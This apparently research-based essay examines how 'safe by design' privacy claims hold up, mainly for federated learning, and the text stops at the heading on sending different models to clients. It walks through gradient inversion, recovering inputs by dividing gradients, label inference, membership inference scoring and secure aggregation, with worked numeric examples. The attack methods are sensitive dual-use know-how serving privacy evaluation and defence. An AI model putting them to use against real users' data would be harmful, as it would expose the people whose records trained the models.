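# How architectural safety claims hold up under attack, judged by the record of privacy-preserving machine learning

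## What is an architectural safety claim, and why test it on privacy?

Privacy-preserving machine learning is the study of how to train models on personal data, such as medical records or typed messages, without exposing the people the data describe. Some methods keep the data on users' phones. Others publish artificial records in place of real ones, or add calculated random noise during training. Many of these methods came with the claim that the system is safe because of how it is built. Such a claim is an *architectural safety claim* when nobody has backed it with a proof against a stated adversary or a serious attempt to break the system.

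Claims of this form also appear in AI safety, where a developer may argue that a model is harmless because it has no means of acting on the world. Privacy researchers have publicly attacked their own field's versions for about ten years, and the results give some idea of how much protection a system's structure can provide by itself.

### The argument and its missing premise

The usual argument runs like this:

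1. The system has structural property S.
2. S closes one route to the harm.
3. Therefore the harm will not happen.

The conclusion follows only if no other route to the harm exists, a premise that people who make the argument seldom state.

The slogan "the data never leave the phone" is an architectural safety claim. In April 2017, *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017) announced Google's method for training one shared model across many phones. Each phone improves the model using its own data and sends back only a summary of the changes. The training data stay on the device, "all while ensuring privacy", as the announcement put it. *Paper summary* (2017), a blog post from the same month, stated the inference explicitly: "your privacy is preserved since your data remains on your device".

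Property S holds here. Someone who broke into the data centre would find no store of raw training data, because Google never collected one. But the phone does send an update computed from the private data. Whether the update reveals that data depends on what the update contains, so keeping the data on the phone doesn't settle the question. McMahan and Ramage did not rely on location alone. The same announcement described a cryptographic protocol, not yet in production, that would stop the server from inspecting any single phone's update.

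The claim "no real record is published" works the same way. A company fits a generator to real records and releases its artificial output, called synthetic data. Nobody can look up a neighbour's row, because no row belongs to a real person. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, found people describing such data as "safe by construction" or "anonymous by construction", often without naming any attacker. An attacker still has a possible route, because the generator learned from real people and its output may carry traces of them.

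*PETs and AI* (De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues), the record of a March 2025 seminar on privacy-enhancing technologies, draws the standard distinction between input privacy (nobody sees anyone else's raw data) and output privacy (the published result does not identify individuals). Keeping data on the phone is an input privacy measure. The finished model is an output, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, warns that a model can leak its training data even when the training method kept those data confidential throughout.

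Evidence can refute architectural claims, which is a virtue. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a single counterexample refutes a claim that a measure is enough, typically when an attacker "steps outside" the designer's model and does something the designer had not considered. No observation can refute a claim that a measure is *necessary*, because nobody can observe that a system without it is secure. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't show whether a stronger password is necessary. For the same reason, the broken systems in the privacy record can show that structure was not enough in those cases, but no number of them can show that a formal proof was necessary.

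### Structure, survival and proof

A designer can support the missing premise most easily by pointing to the structure itself, but this is also the weakest support. It gives good reason to think that one route is closed, but no information about the others.

A designer can also invite people to attack the system and report that the attacks failed. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, use the term empirical defences for privacy measures supported in this way. Surviving attacks is evidence of safety, but that evidence is only as good as the attackers were, and it weakens over time. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, points out that "this system is secure" is a universal claim, which no amount of favourable evidence can confirm. The problem is worse in practice for published data because, as Narayanan, Huey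 and Felten (2015) observed in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, nobody can take a dataset back after release, while analysis techniques improve and other revealing datasets become public. A release that survives every attack today therefore becomes easier to break each year, unless the release method has provable privacy properties.

A proof covers every adversary in a stated class, including those with attacks nobody has invented yet, but it covers no adversary outside that class. For example, when NIST ran a competition in the late 1990s to choose a new encryption standard, one candidate cipher, DFC, came with "provable" security because its designers had proved that one component protects against some forms of attack under a certain mathematical model. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, other cryptographers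 then applied attacks from outside that model to weakened versions of the cipher. The designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it still added something.

The best-known guarantee of this kind in privacy is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a system outputs. It is also a property of how a system is built, because the engineer puts a particular kind of randomness into the algorithm and the proof is about that construction. A company that says "our system is private because it adds noise" is making an architectural claim. It makes a much stronger claim about the same structure if it states how much noise it adds, proves what the noise achieves and names the adversary. The important difference among architectural claims is whether anyone has proved or tested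 the structure they rely on.

### Training, and what attackers want from it

Private information gets into a model through training, so some of the mechanics are needed. A model is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, written together as $\theta$. Training repeatedly nudges the parameters so that the model's errors on the training examples shrink. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give the rule for one step, which amounts to

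$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_m)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples in a small random batch, each an input $x$ with its correct answer $y$, and $\eta$ is a small constant that sets the step size. The *loss* on an example measures how wrong the model's output is. The *gradient* of the loss on example $k$, written $g_k$, is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

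For example, suppose a model has one parameter $w$, currently 2, and predicts $w \times x$. The training example is $x = 3$, $y = 9$. The model predicts 6, so the squared error is 9. The gradient of that error is $2 \times (6 - 9) \times 3 = -18$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, the parameter rises to 2.18 and the prediction to 6.54, a little closer to 9. The gradient depends on both private values, 3 and 9. In federated learning, the phone sends gradients, or updates built from them.

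People who attack such systems mostly have one of two goals. The first is *reconstruction*, which means recovering the content of the data. It is older than modern machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to Dinur and Nissim, who showed how to recover individuals' records from published aggregate statistics. The US Census Bureau later did a large-scale study of the risk to its own data, and the findings led it to use differential privacy for the 2020 census.

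*Membership inference* means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone was in the study reveals their diagnosis. Attackers can also use membership inference in reconstruction, to check which candidate records are genuine.

Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker, who can query the model and draw more data from the source, must say which kind of record it was. The simplest strategy is to guess "member" if the model's loss on the record is low, because training lowers the loss on the examples the model saw. Stronger attackers train *shadow models* that imitate the target, some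 with the record in their training data and some without, and check which group the target resembles.

### Threat models and adaptive attacks

Whether a system is private depends on who is attacking it. A *threat model* specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker sees and controls, and what counts as success. For the phone system, plausible attackers include a thief in the data centre, the company that runs the server, another phone owner who takes part in the training, and a stranger who can only query the finished model. Keeping the data on the phone defeats the thief looking for raw data, but showing that the system is private against the others takes separate arguments. Researchers also distinguish an *honest-but-curious* party, who follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives, from a *malicious* one, who also departs from the protocol.

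The attacker's knowledge matters too. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" for attackers who know everything about the system, "black-box" for those who know little or nothing about how it works and can at most query it, and "gray-box" for those in between. A working group at the seminar that De Cristofaro and colleagues organised wanted every privacy claim to specify its threat model, the technology used and the degree of protection. The group considered a vague claim with no clear adversary enough reason to call a product fake.

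A defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes the adversary as moving last. If the defender changes how the model trains, the attacker trains the shadow models in the same way and recalibrates. A perfect score against attackers who don't adapt in this way does not show that the defence is effective.

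Researchers have known for years that a defence should be tested with attacks adapted to it, but they still often skip this step. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against model inversion, a form of reconstruction that recovers a representative image of a class, such as one person's face, from a trained classifier. Evaluators had often run a standard attack at its published settings, even when the defence changed the gradients that the attack follows. Simple adjustments to the attack raised the measured leakage of leading defences on a dataset of faces by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, and several of the defences with the best claimed results had some of the larger increases.

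### Keeping score

Accuracy, the share of correct guesses, is a bad score for a membership attack, though it is the obvious one. Suppose a hospital trained a model on data from 1,000 patients, and a tester tries two attacks on those patients and on 1,000 outsiders.

| | Patients named | Outsiders named | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 600 | 400 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
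| Attack Y | 20 | 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 51% |

The true positive rate is the share of members the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Attack X has higher accuracy, but its flags are right only 60% of the time, which is not much better than a coin flip. Attack Y looks almost useless judged by accuracy, but it exposes the private information of 20 patients and is wrong about only one of the 21 people it flags.

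Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss attack on an image classifier and got 60% accuracy. On the 1% of images where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Its accuracy came from recognising images that were *not* in the training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 0% of members. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed scoring attacks by their true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, and *LeakBoost*, a 2026 attack paper, still treats this as the convention.

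The convention has two weaknesses. First, testers usually use equal numbers of members and non-members. If the hospital's 1,000 patients live among a million other people, attack Y's false positive rate of 0.1% means 1,000 wrong accusations alongside the 20 right ones. Reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.001%, as Carlini and colleagues also suggest, comes closer to that situation. Second, the score is an average over people. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals only whether one particular person is in the data. That person has no privacy, yet across a dataset of $|D|$ records, any attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most $1/|D|$, so the defence looks better the more records the tester adds. They propose scoring the most vulnerable records separately.

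### Why privacy makes a useful record

Most safety claims are hard to check because nobody agrees on what failure would look like, or because failure would be too rare or too harmful to wait for. Privacy claims are easier to check because the researcher running the experiment has the training data and can compare the attacker's guess with it. People also publish their attacks, often with code, and others rerun them against the next defence.

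Privacy also has a formal standard, differential privacy, which limits how far *any* membership attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate, so attack results can be compared directly with the guarantee. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) explains how to interpret such guarantees and lists common pitfalls in implementing them in software.

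This definition of failure leaves out some harms. *The 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), a report on privacy technology and human rights, argues that the usual threat models are too narrow because they reduce privacy to confidentiality and neglect harms to groups. De Cristofaro and colleagues give the example of targeted advertising, where a company can protect personal data well and still amplify the privacy threats that people face. The published attacks measure leakage about the people in the training data, so a system could resist all of them and still be used for surveillance.

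## Why was federated learning thought private, and what does a gradient reveal?

What a server can learn from a phone's update depends on how the phone computes it.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues set out the standard procedure, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), a paper that first appeared in 2016. One round has four steps:

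1. The server picks a random subset of the phones and sends each one the model's current parameters.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data in the ordinary way, nudging the parameters after every small batch. It may go through its data several times.
3. Each phone sends back its new parameters. The server knows the old ones, so it can subtract them to get the phone's update.
4. The server averages the results, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

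If phone $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and returns parameters $\theta_k$, and the phones in the round hold $n$ examples between them, the new model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

For example, adding a second parameter to the earlier model, which predicts $w \times x$, makes it predict $wx + b$. The server sends out $w = 2$ and $b = 0$. One phone holds the example $x = 3$, $y = 9$. The gradient of its squared error is −18 for $w$, as before, and −6 for $b$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the phone returns $w = 2.18$ and $b = 0.06$. A second phone, holding $x = 1$, $y = 4$, returns $w = 2.04$ and $b = 0.04$. The next round starts from the averages, $w = 2.11$ and $b = 0.05$.

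Each phone here took a single step, so its update is just its gradient multiplied by the learning rate, with the sign reversed. Most early attacks target this simple version. In practice, phones usually take several steps to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on posts by more than 500,000 users of a social network. The predictor took 820 rounds to reach their target accuracy with single steps, and 35 with federated averaging, in which phones take several steps per round. In Google's production system, which Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), a few hundred phones typically took part in each round.

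### What Google claimed, and what others made of it

McMahan and colleagues claimed that federated learning had "distinct privacy advantages" over training on data stored in a data centre. Each phone sends only the minimal update needed to improve one model, and the server can discard the update after applying it. The server doesn't need to know who sent the update, so phones could use an anonymising network such as Tor. They also cited the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it. They expected updates to contain "much less", but the theorem only sets an upper limit and allows an update to contain as much information as the data.

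McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required" and that the size of the privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain. They noted in a footnote that if a model represents text only as the set of words in it, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They described the summed gradients of a denser model, such as an image classifier, as a harder target, "though attacks are still possible". They left stronger guarantees, from cryptography or differential privacy, to future work.

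The public announcement of April 2017 had no equivalent of that footnote. McMahan and Ramage told readers that the server averages updates immediately and does not store them individually. Google had not yet deployed *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. The analyst firm Constellation Research, in a note on the announcement, described the protocol as if it were already running, "meaning no person's data can be exposed on its own".

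Google did not always use secure aggregation. In *Applied Federated Learning*, Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) described a model for Google's phone keyboard that the company trained on users' phones without secure aggregation or differential privacy. They wrote that federated learning still had "clear privacy advantages even in its most basic form", but acknowledged that it requires trusting the server with each phone's update. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) omits such qualifications and presents federated learning as a way to keep users' information from leaking "given the central tenet that no data leaves the device".

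Google's own marketing was more careful than this. In Google AI's undated online comic *Building better products with on-device data and privacy by default*, a manager asks, "what if the data never leaves your device?" An intern then asks whether someone could reconstruct the data from the results the phone sends. The other characters answer with encryption and secure aggregation, and later add differential privacy to stop the model memorising one person's data. Their reassurance therefore depends on two extra protections, and the 2018 keyboard model had neither.

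### The first warnings

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) called shared training "fundamentally broken". The paper's attacker is an ordinary participant who trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to make images that the shared model accepts as members of a chosen class. The attacker feeds these fakes back into the training under a false label. The victim's device must then learn to distinguish the real images from the fakes more finely, so its updates reveal more detail. In the paper's example, the generator produced a convincing likeness of a person whose photographs were on the victim's phone.

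Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, objected that this attack does not recover anyone's training data. The generator produces a typical member of a class, which resembles the victim's pictures only if all members look alike, as photographs of one person do. Any working face recogniser must contain such information. Melis and colleagues looked instead for leaks of information irrelevant to the model's task, and found many. From updates to a model learning to classify gender, they could tell with a perfect score which batches contained people wearing sunglasses. They could also tell when photographs of a particular person entered the training data.

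They also turned McMahan and colleagues' footnote into an attack. Language models usually begin with a table that has one row of numbers for each word, and only the rows for words in the current batch get a non-zero gradient. An attacker can therefore check whether all the words of a known text appear in a batch. The same check works on lists of places that people have visited. On location data, the attack found every record that was in the batch. With 100 records in a batch, 99% of the records it flagged were really there, but with 2,000 only 62% were. Most of these experiments had two participants, and the attacks on images weakened once there were more than about a dozen.

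In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out that gradients can leak local data even to an honest-but-curious server.

### Recovering an input by division

In one common case the server needs only division. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every input. Neuron $i$ multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $W_{ij}$, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias:

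$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i$$

Let $\delta_i$ be the rate at which the loss $L$ changes as $z_i$ changes. This is the neuron's error signal. Raising the bias by a small amount raises $z_i$ by the same amount. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ by that amount raises $z_i$ by $x_j$ times as much. By the chain rule, the gradients are therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j$$

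Dividing the second by the first cancels the error signal and leaves $x_j$, the private input, whenever $\delta_i$ is not zero.

If the input is (3, 5) and the error signal is 0.4, the phone sends weight gradients of (1.2, 2.0) and a bias gradient of 0.4. The server recovers the input by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient: 1.2 / 0.4 = 3 and 2.0 / 0.4 = 5. The same calculation works on the first phone in the earlier example, whose parameters changed by 0.18 and 0.06. Dividing 0.18 by 0.06 gives 3, the phone's private $x$.

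Averaging over a batch interferes with this. Add a second example, with input (7, 1) and error signal 0.1:

| | Weight gradients | Bias gradient | Result of division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | (1.2, 2.0) | 0.4 | (3, 5) |
| Example B | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.1 | (7, 1) |
| Average of A and B | (0.95, 1.05) | 0.25 | (3.8, 4.2) |

The server now gets (3.8, 4.2), a weighted average of the two records in which A counts four times as much as B because A's error signal is four times as large.

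This protection is unreliable because a layer has many neurons, and each one mixes the batch in different proportions. In many networks, some examples switch a neuron off and so contribute nothing to its gradient. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dealing Doubt*, a survey of these attacks, that an example leaks if it is the only one that activates a neuron. This may happen by chance, and a malicious server can alter the model to make it happen.

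Google's 2018 keyboard model was a logistic regression, effectively a single neuron of this kind. Its inputs included the day of the week, the hour, and how many suggestions the user had seen and clicked. Each day had its own input, set to 1 for the current day and 0 for the others. The gradient for the current day therefore equals the error signal, so the division works even without a bias. If a phone had stored only one example, the server could in principle have read all the inputs from its update, and the sign of the error signal would have shown whether the user clicked. Users relied on Google to aggregate the updates and discard them, as Yang and colleagues had more or less said.

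Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result in *Inverting Gradients*. If a network begins with fully connected layers, an attacker can reconstruct its input from the gradient for one example, whatever kinds of layer come afterwards. But image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. The filter's gradient adds up the contributions from all those positions, so division can't separate them, even when the gradient comes from a single image.

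### Gradient matching

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, got round this by searching for the input. The server has the model's parameters and the phone's gradient $g$, so it can test any guess:

1. Start with a random input $x'$ and a random label $y'$.
2. Run them through the model and compute their gradient $g'$.
3. Measure the squared distance between the two gradients, $\lVert g' - g \rVert^2$.
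4. Adjust $x'$ and $y'$ slightly, in the direction that reduces the distance.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the gradients agree.

This works like training, except that the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the data. Suppose the attacker sees the first phone's gradient, (−18, −6), and guesses $x' = 1$, $y' = 3$. The guess has gradient (−2, −2), at a squared distance of 272 from the phone's gradient. Changing the guess to $x' = 2$, $y' = 6.5$ gives (−10, −5) and reduces the squared distance to 65. At $x' = 3$, $y' = 9$, the distance is zero.

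Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-56, an image classifier, using digits, small photographs of objects, and faces, and recovered images almost identical to the originals. They also recovered three sentences, with a few words wrong, from the gradients of BERT, a language model. This leak was much more serious than earlier ones because the attacker needed no similar data to start from and got back the actual training examples.

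The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The attack worked only for batches of up to eight images and for images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. Zhu and colleagues had to modify ResNet-56 to make its gradients smoother, and they used random parameters in every experiment, as if training had not yet begun. When they tested defences, adding enough noise to stop the attack cut the model's accuracy from 76% to about 45%. Setting the smallest gradient entries to zero worked better, and they recommended it, but Shi and colleagues list a later attack that recovered data despite such pruning.

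The attack also often got the label wrong. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the attacker can work out the label directly from the gradient. A classifier's last layer has one neuron for each possible label, and in standard training each neuron's error signal is the probability the model gave that label, minus 1 if the label is correct. Suppose the model gives "cat" 20%, "dog" 50% and "horse" 30%, and the picture shows a cat. The error signals are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the correct label's signal is negative, and the attacker can see this in the signs of the last layer's gradients. In tests on three datasets of small images, this method found the right label every time, while *Deep Leakage from Gradients* found it in 79% to 90% of cases. The *iDLG* method needs a separate gradient for each example. The label can itself be the secret, as in a next-word predictor, where it is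 the word the user typed next.

### Attacking trained networks

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that an honest-but-curious server could use on realistic networks. They argued that the *size* of a gradient mostly shows how well the model already fits an example, while its *direction* carries information about the content. In a trained network gradients are small, so matching them by squared distance works badly. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way whatever their lengths, and minimised

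$$1 - \frac{\langle g', g\rangle}{\lVert g'\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The last term penalises guesses that look like static, because neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be similar. They also replaced the search method, which mattered even more. In a test on a trained network, going back to squared distance lowered their quality score from 20.1 to 15.1, and going back to the old search method lowered it to 5.1.

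The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, and a higher value means that the reconstruction is closer to the original. On 100 images of 32 × 32 pixels, the averages were:

| Network | Squared distance, old search method | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, random parameters | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet, random parameters | 10.3 | 19.8 |
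| ResNet, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

In the setting its inventors had chosen, the older attack worked far better than the new one, but it failed completely on a trained ResNet. Anyone who had tested federated learning on a realistic network against that attack alone would have concluded that gradients were safe. The new attack produced recognisable pictures from the trained ResNet, and it also worked on larger photographs and a trained network of 152 layers. Results varied a lot between images. The attack reconstructed a picture of two fish clearly but recovered almost nothing from one of a black swan.

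Geiping and colleagues then tried to reconstruct 100 small images from their averaged gradient. Most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but in a few the pictured object was still easy to identify. The owners of those few images had little protection, which an average score across all 100 would have hidden. They also recovered information after several local training steps, as in federated averaging, though those tests used an untrained network and at most eight images. They assumed throughout that the attacker already knew the labels.

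They concluded that differential privacy "remains the only way to guarantee security". Their experiments do not support the word "only", for the reason Herley gave about claims of necessity. The experiments did show that an honest-but-curious server could sometimes reconstruct private images, which refutes the claim that data are private if they stay on the device.

These results are old and come from small experiments. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that Geiping and colleagues' attack reconstructed data poorly under practical federated averaging, even when the server knew the details of the phone's training. But in *Two Models are Better than One* (2022), Suliman and Leith recovered typed words and sentences by attacking the next-word model in Google's keyboard.

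### The premise that failed

The phone computes its update by applying a training procedure to its private data and the parameters the server sent. The server knows both the procedure and the parameters, so it can try to work backwards from the update to the data.

Whether a reconstruction succeeds depends partly on how many different datasets would have produced the same update. If the example model had only the parameter $w$, a gradient of −18 would not reveal whether the phone held $x = 3$, $y = 9$ or $x = 1$, $y = 11$, because both produce it. With the second parameter, the two cases have different gradients. Such coincidences are less likely in image classifiers, which usually have more parameters than an image has pixels, and more likely when the gradient is averaged over many examples. An attacker also benefits from knowing whether a reconstruction is correct, and *No More Guessing*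 (2026) presents an attack with verifiable results.

Companies that run these systems have come to treat updates as sensitive. Apple's engineers wrote in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) that individual updates contain "high dimensional information directly related to on-device stored data", and described encrypting the updates and adding noise to them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) recounts that Google changed its definition of federated learning in 2024 to one based on privacy principles rather than on which part of the system does what.

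## Do the attacks survive realistic training and secure aggregation?

Defenders of federated learning accept that gradient matching can recover private images but argue that it works only under conditions that real systems rarely meet. In the early experiments, clients took a single training step on a tiny batch, and the attacker knew the labels. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that relaxing some of the attackers' strong assumptions substantially weakened the attacks.

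### Ordinary training conditions

Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such conditions one at a time in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that tries to reconstruct images.

Extra local steps make this attack less accurate because the server sees only the total change. The phone in the earlier example held $x = 3$, $y = 9$, and its first step moved the parameters from $w = 2$, $b = 0$ to 2.18 and 0.06. A second step on the same example moves them to 2.324 and 0.108. A server that mistakes the total for one step still gets $x = 3$ by division, but calculates $y$ as 11.4. In larger networks, the same mistake also distorts the reconstructed inputs.

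Du and colleagues measured how well an attacker could reconstruct batches of eight small images after different numbers of local training steps. They used the LPIPS score, where 0 means the reconstruction looks identical to the original, and they count anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. An attack like that of Geiping and colleagues scored 0.005 after one step, 0.04 after two, 0.12 after four and 0.23 after eight. In a related test, clients split their data into several batches, and reconstruction failed as the number of batches grew, even when the attacker knew the clients' training settings.

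The attacks also did well only on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. When Du and colleagues trained nine image classifiers for 100 rounds and attacked them in every round, the attacks worked only early in training. Even successful reconstructions could lose the private part of a picture, such as one that showed the outline of a clock but not the time.

These results make a passive server much less threatening than the first papers suggested, but clients whose data are used early in training are still unprotected, and every model that starts from random parameters goes through that stage. In *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 107 publications and agreed that gradient matching depends heavily on the experimental set-up, but they warned that the usual image-similarity scores often underestimate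 the privacy risk. For example, a reconstructed photograph can score badly because it is distorted but still show who is in it.

### Training mode and inference mode

Many early attacks also assumed that clients train their networks in inference mode, which is meant for finished models. Clients normally use training mode, which makes attacks harder. The difference comes from *batch normalisation* layers, which image networks often contain and which rescale the numbers passing through them using a mean and a variance. In inference mode, these are fixed running averages. In training mode, the layer calculates them from the current batch, so the rescaling depends on the images the attacker is trying to find.

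In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh and colleagues attacked clients in training mode and reconstructed medical images. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues object in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) that these reconstructions relied heavily on knowledge of how such images are structured, which would not transfer easily to ordinary photographs. Hospitals would still be at risk, since an attacker would probably know what a scan looks like. But the reliance on prior knowledge makes the results harder to interpret, because some of the detail in a reconstruction may come from that knowledge rather than the patient's data.

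Valadi and colleagues first built a stronger attack, so that a failure would be informative. After a training step, a client typically sets its running mean to 90% of the old value plus 10% of the batch's mean, and it may send the result to the server. If the server sends out a running mean of 2 and gets back 2.3, the batch's mean was $10 \times 2.3 - 9 \times 2 = 5$. The attacker can then look for images that produce exactly that mean. Earlier attackers used the blended value, 2.3 in this example, although they had enough information to calculate the batch's mean.

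Even this attack usually failed. Three object detectors, which locate and label things in a picture, leaked nothing recognisable in training mode, even from a single image. Of five modern classifiers for large photographs, only Swin-T partly leaked its input, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the reconstruction to noise.

Whether a network leaked often depended on details that its designers had not chosen for privacy. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of the ResNet-18 classifier that have the same depth, width and capacity but differ in whether normalisation comes before or after the main calculation in each block. Only one version leaked recognisable images in training mode. Swin-T's successor resisted the attack on large photographs, but leaked fully once they had adapted the network to small ones. A developer could therefore lose the protection through a routine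 design change without noticing.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable in modern systems tuned for performance. Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, so they have an interest in the answer. But they acknowledge that they tested one target per setting, judged success partly by eye, and excluded attackers who use a model trained on similar images. They also warn that common medical imaging systems resemble the setups that leaked, so the conclusion doesn't cover one of the main recommended uses of federated learning.

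### Missing information or a weak search?

A failed attack can mean that the gradient doesn't contain enough information, or that the attacker searched badly. Only the first would protect clients against better attackers.

In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute an older attack's failure to its search. In their tests, the attack stopped at noisy images whose gradients were 0.15 to 0.2 away from the true one. Many researchers had taken such images for alternative solutions, meaning different inputs with practically the same gradient. But when Fan and colleagues added noise to the true images, even quite strong noise moved the gradient by less than 0.1, so the older attack had stopped before reaching a solution. Their own attack, FedLeak, matches only selected parts of the gradient and changes how the search moves. They report that it lets an honest-but-curious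 server reconstruct data accurately under conditions taken from federated learning studies and industrial software.

Valadi and colleagues attribute the attacks' failure to missing information. They moved in small steps from random noise towards the true image and checked whether each step reduced the gradient mismatch more than ten random steps of the same size. For the object detectors in training mode, a random step reduced the mismatch more about 90% of the time, so the mismatch gives an attacker starting from noise almost no guidance towards the image. For two of the classifiers, in versions adapted to small images, the step towards the true image was nearly always better, but the attack still failed. Valadi and colleagues think this is because many different images fit those gradients about equally well, though a poor search could produce the same pattern.

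Valadi and colleagues recovered a faint image from one object detector, YOLOv8-nano, in inference mode, but only when they calculated with extra decimal precision. At ordinary precision the attack returned a uniform image, so a tester would have wrongly recorded the system as safe. Valadi and colleagues compared their attack with older training-mode methods but not with FedLeak, so the disagreement remains open.

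### The Swedish hospital pilot

Valadi and colleagues motivate their study with a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, concluded that the models the providers exchanged might contain sensitive information, and that an attack, though difficult, could expose one participant's data to another. Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended because of this conclusion, despite its clear potential to improve care.

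The public record suggests that IMY was assessing a proposal rather than shutting down a working system. IMY's *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023), a presentation about the pilot, names the providers as Sahlgrenska University Hospital and Region Halland, with support from the research centre AI Sweden. It also states that the project used no real personal data. No patient's records were therefore at risk during the pilot. AI Sweden's *Regulatory Pilot Testbed* describes the pilot's purpose as legal guidance. One co-author of the feasibility study works at AI Sweden.

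The study can't show that IMY was wrong, either. The Swedish model used tables of patient data, whereas Valadi and colleagues tested only images and leave open whether their conclusions apply to other data. *No More Guessing* disputes the impression that tabular data are less vulnerable. People can judge by eye whether a reconstructed photograph is plausible, but they can't easily do this with a row of numbers, so attackers have had trouble showing that they succeeded. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided somebody assesses the specific risks.

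### How secure aggregation works

So far the server has seen each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. Suppose three clients, A, B and C, have updates of 5, 2 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 30 for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 45 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
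|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +30, +12 | 47 |
| B | 2 | −30, +45 | 17 |
| C | 4 | −12, −45 | −53 |
| Sum | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The server adds 47, 17 and −53 and gets 11, the sum of the true updates, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real protocols mask every number in the update this way, using arithmetic that makes each masked number look completely random. They can still finish if some clients drop out, as long as enough remain.

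This protects clients in two ways. The sum mixes their data, and if something private still shows up in it, the server can't tell whose it was. Both protections depend on having enough honest clients. If only A and B took part, the sum would be 7, and A could subtract its own 5 to get B's update exactly. The Swedish pilot had two participants, so secure aggregation could not have hidden either provider's update from the other if both received the sum.

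### Sending different models to different clients

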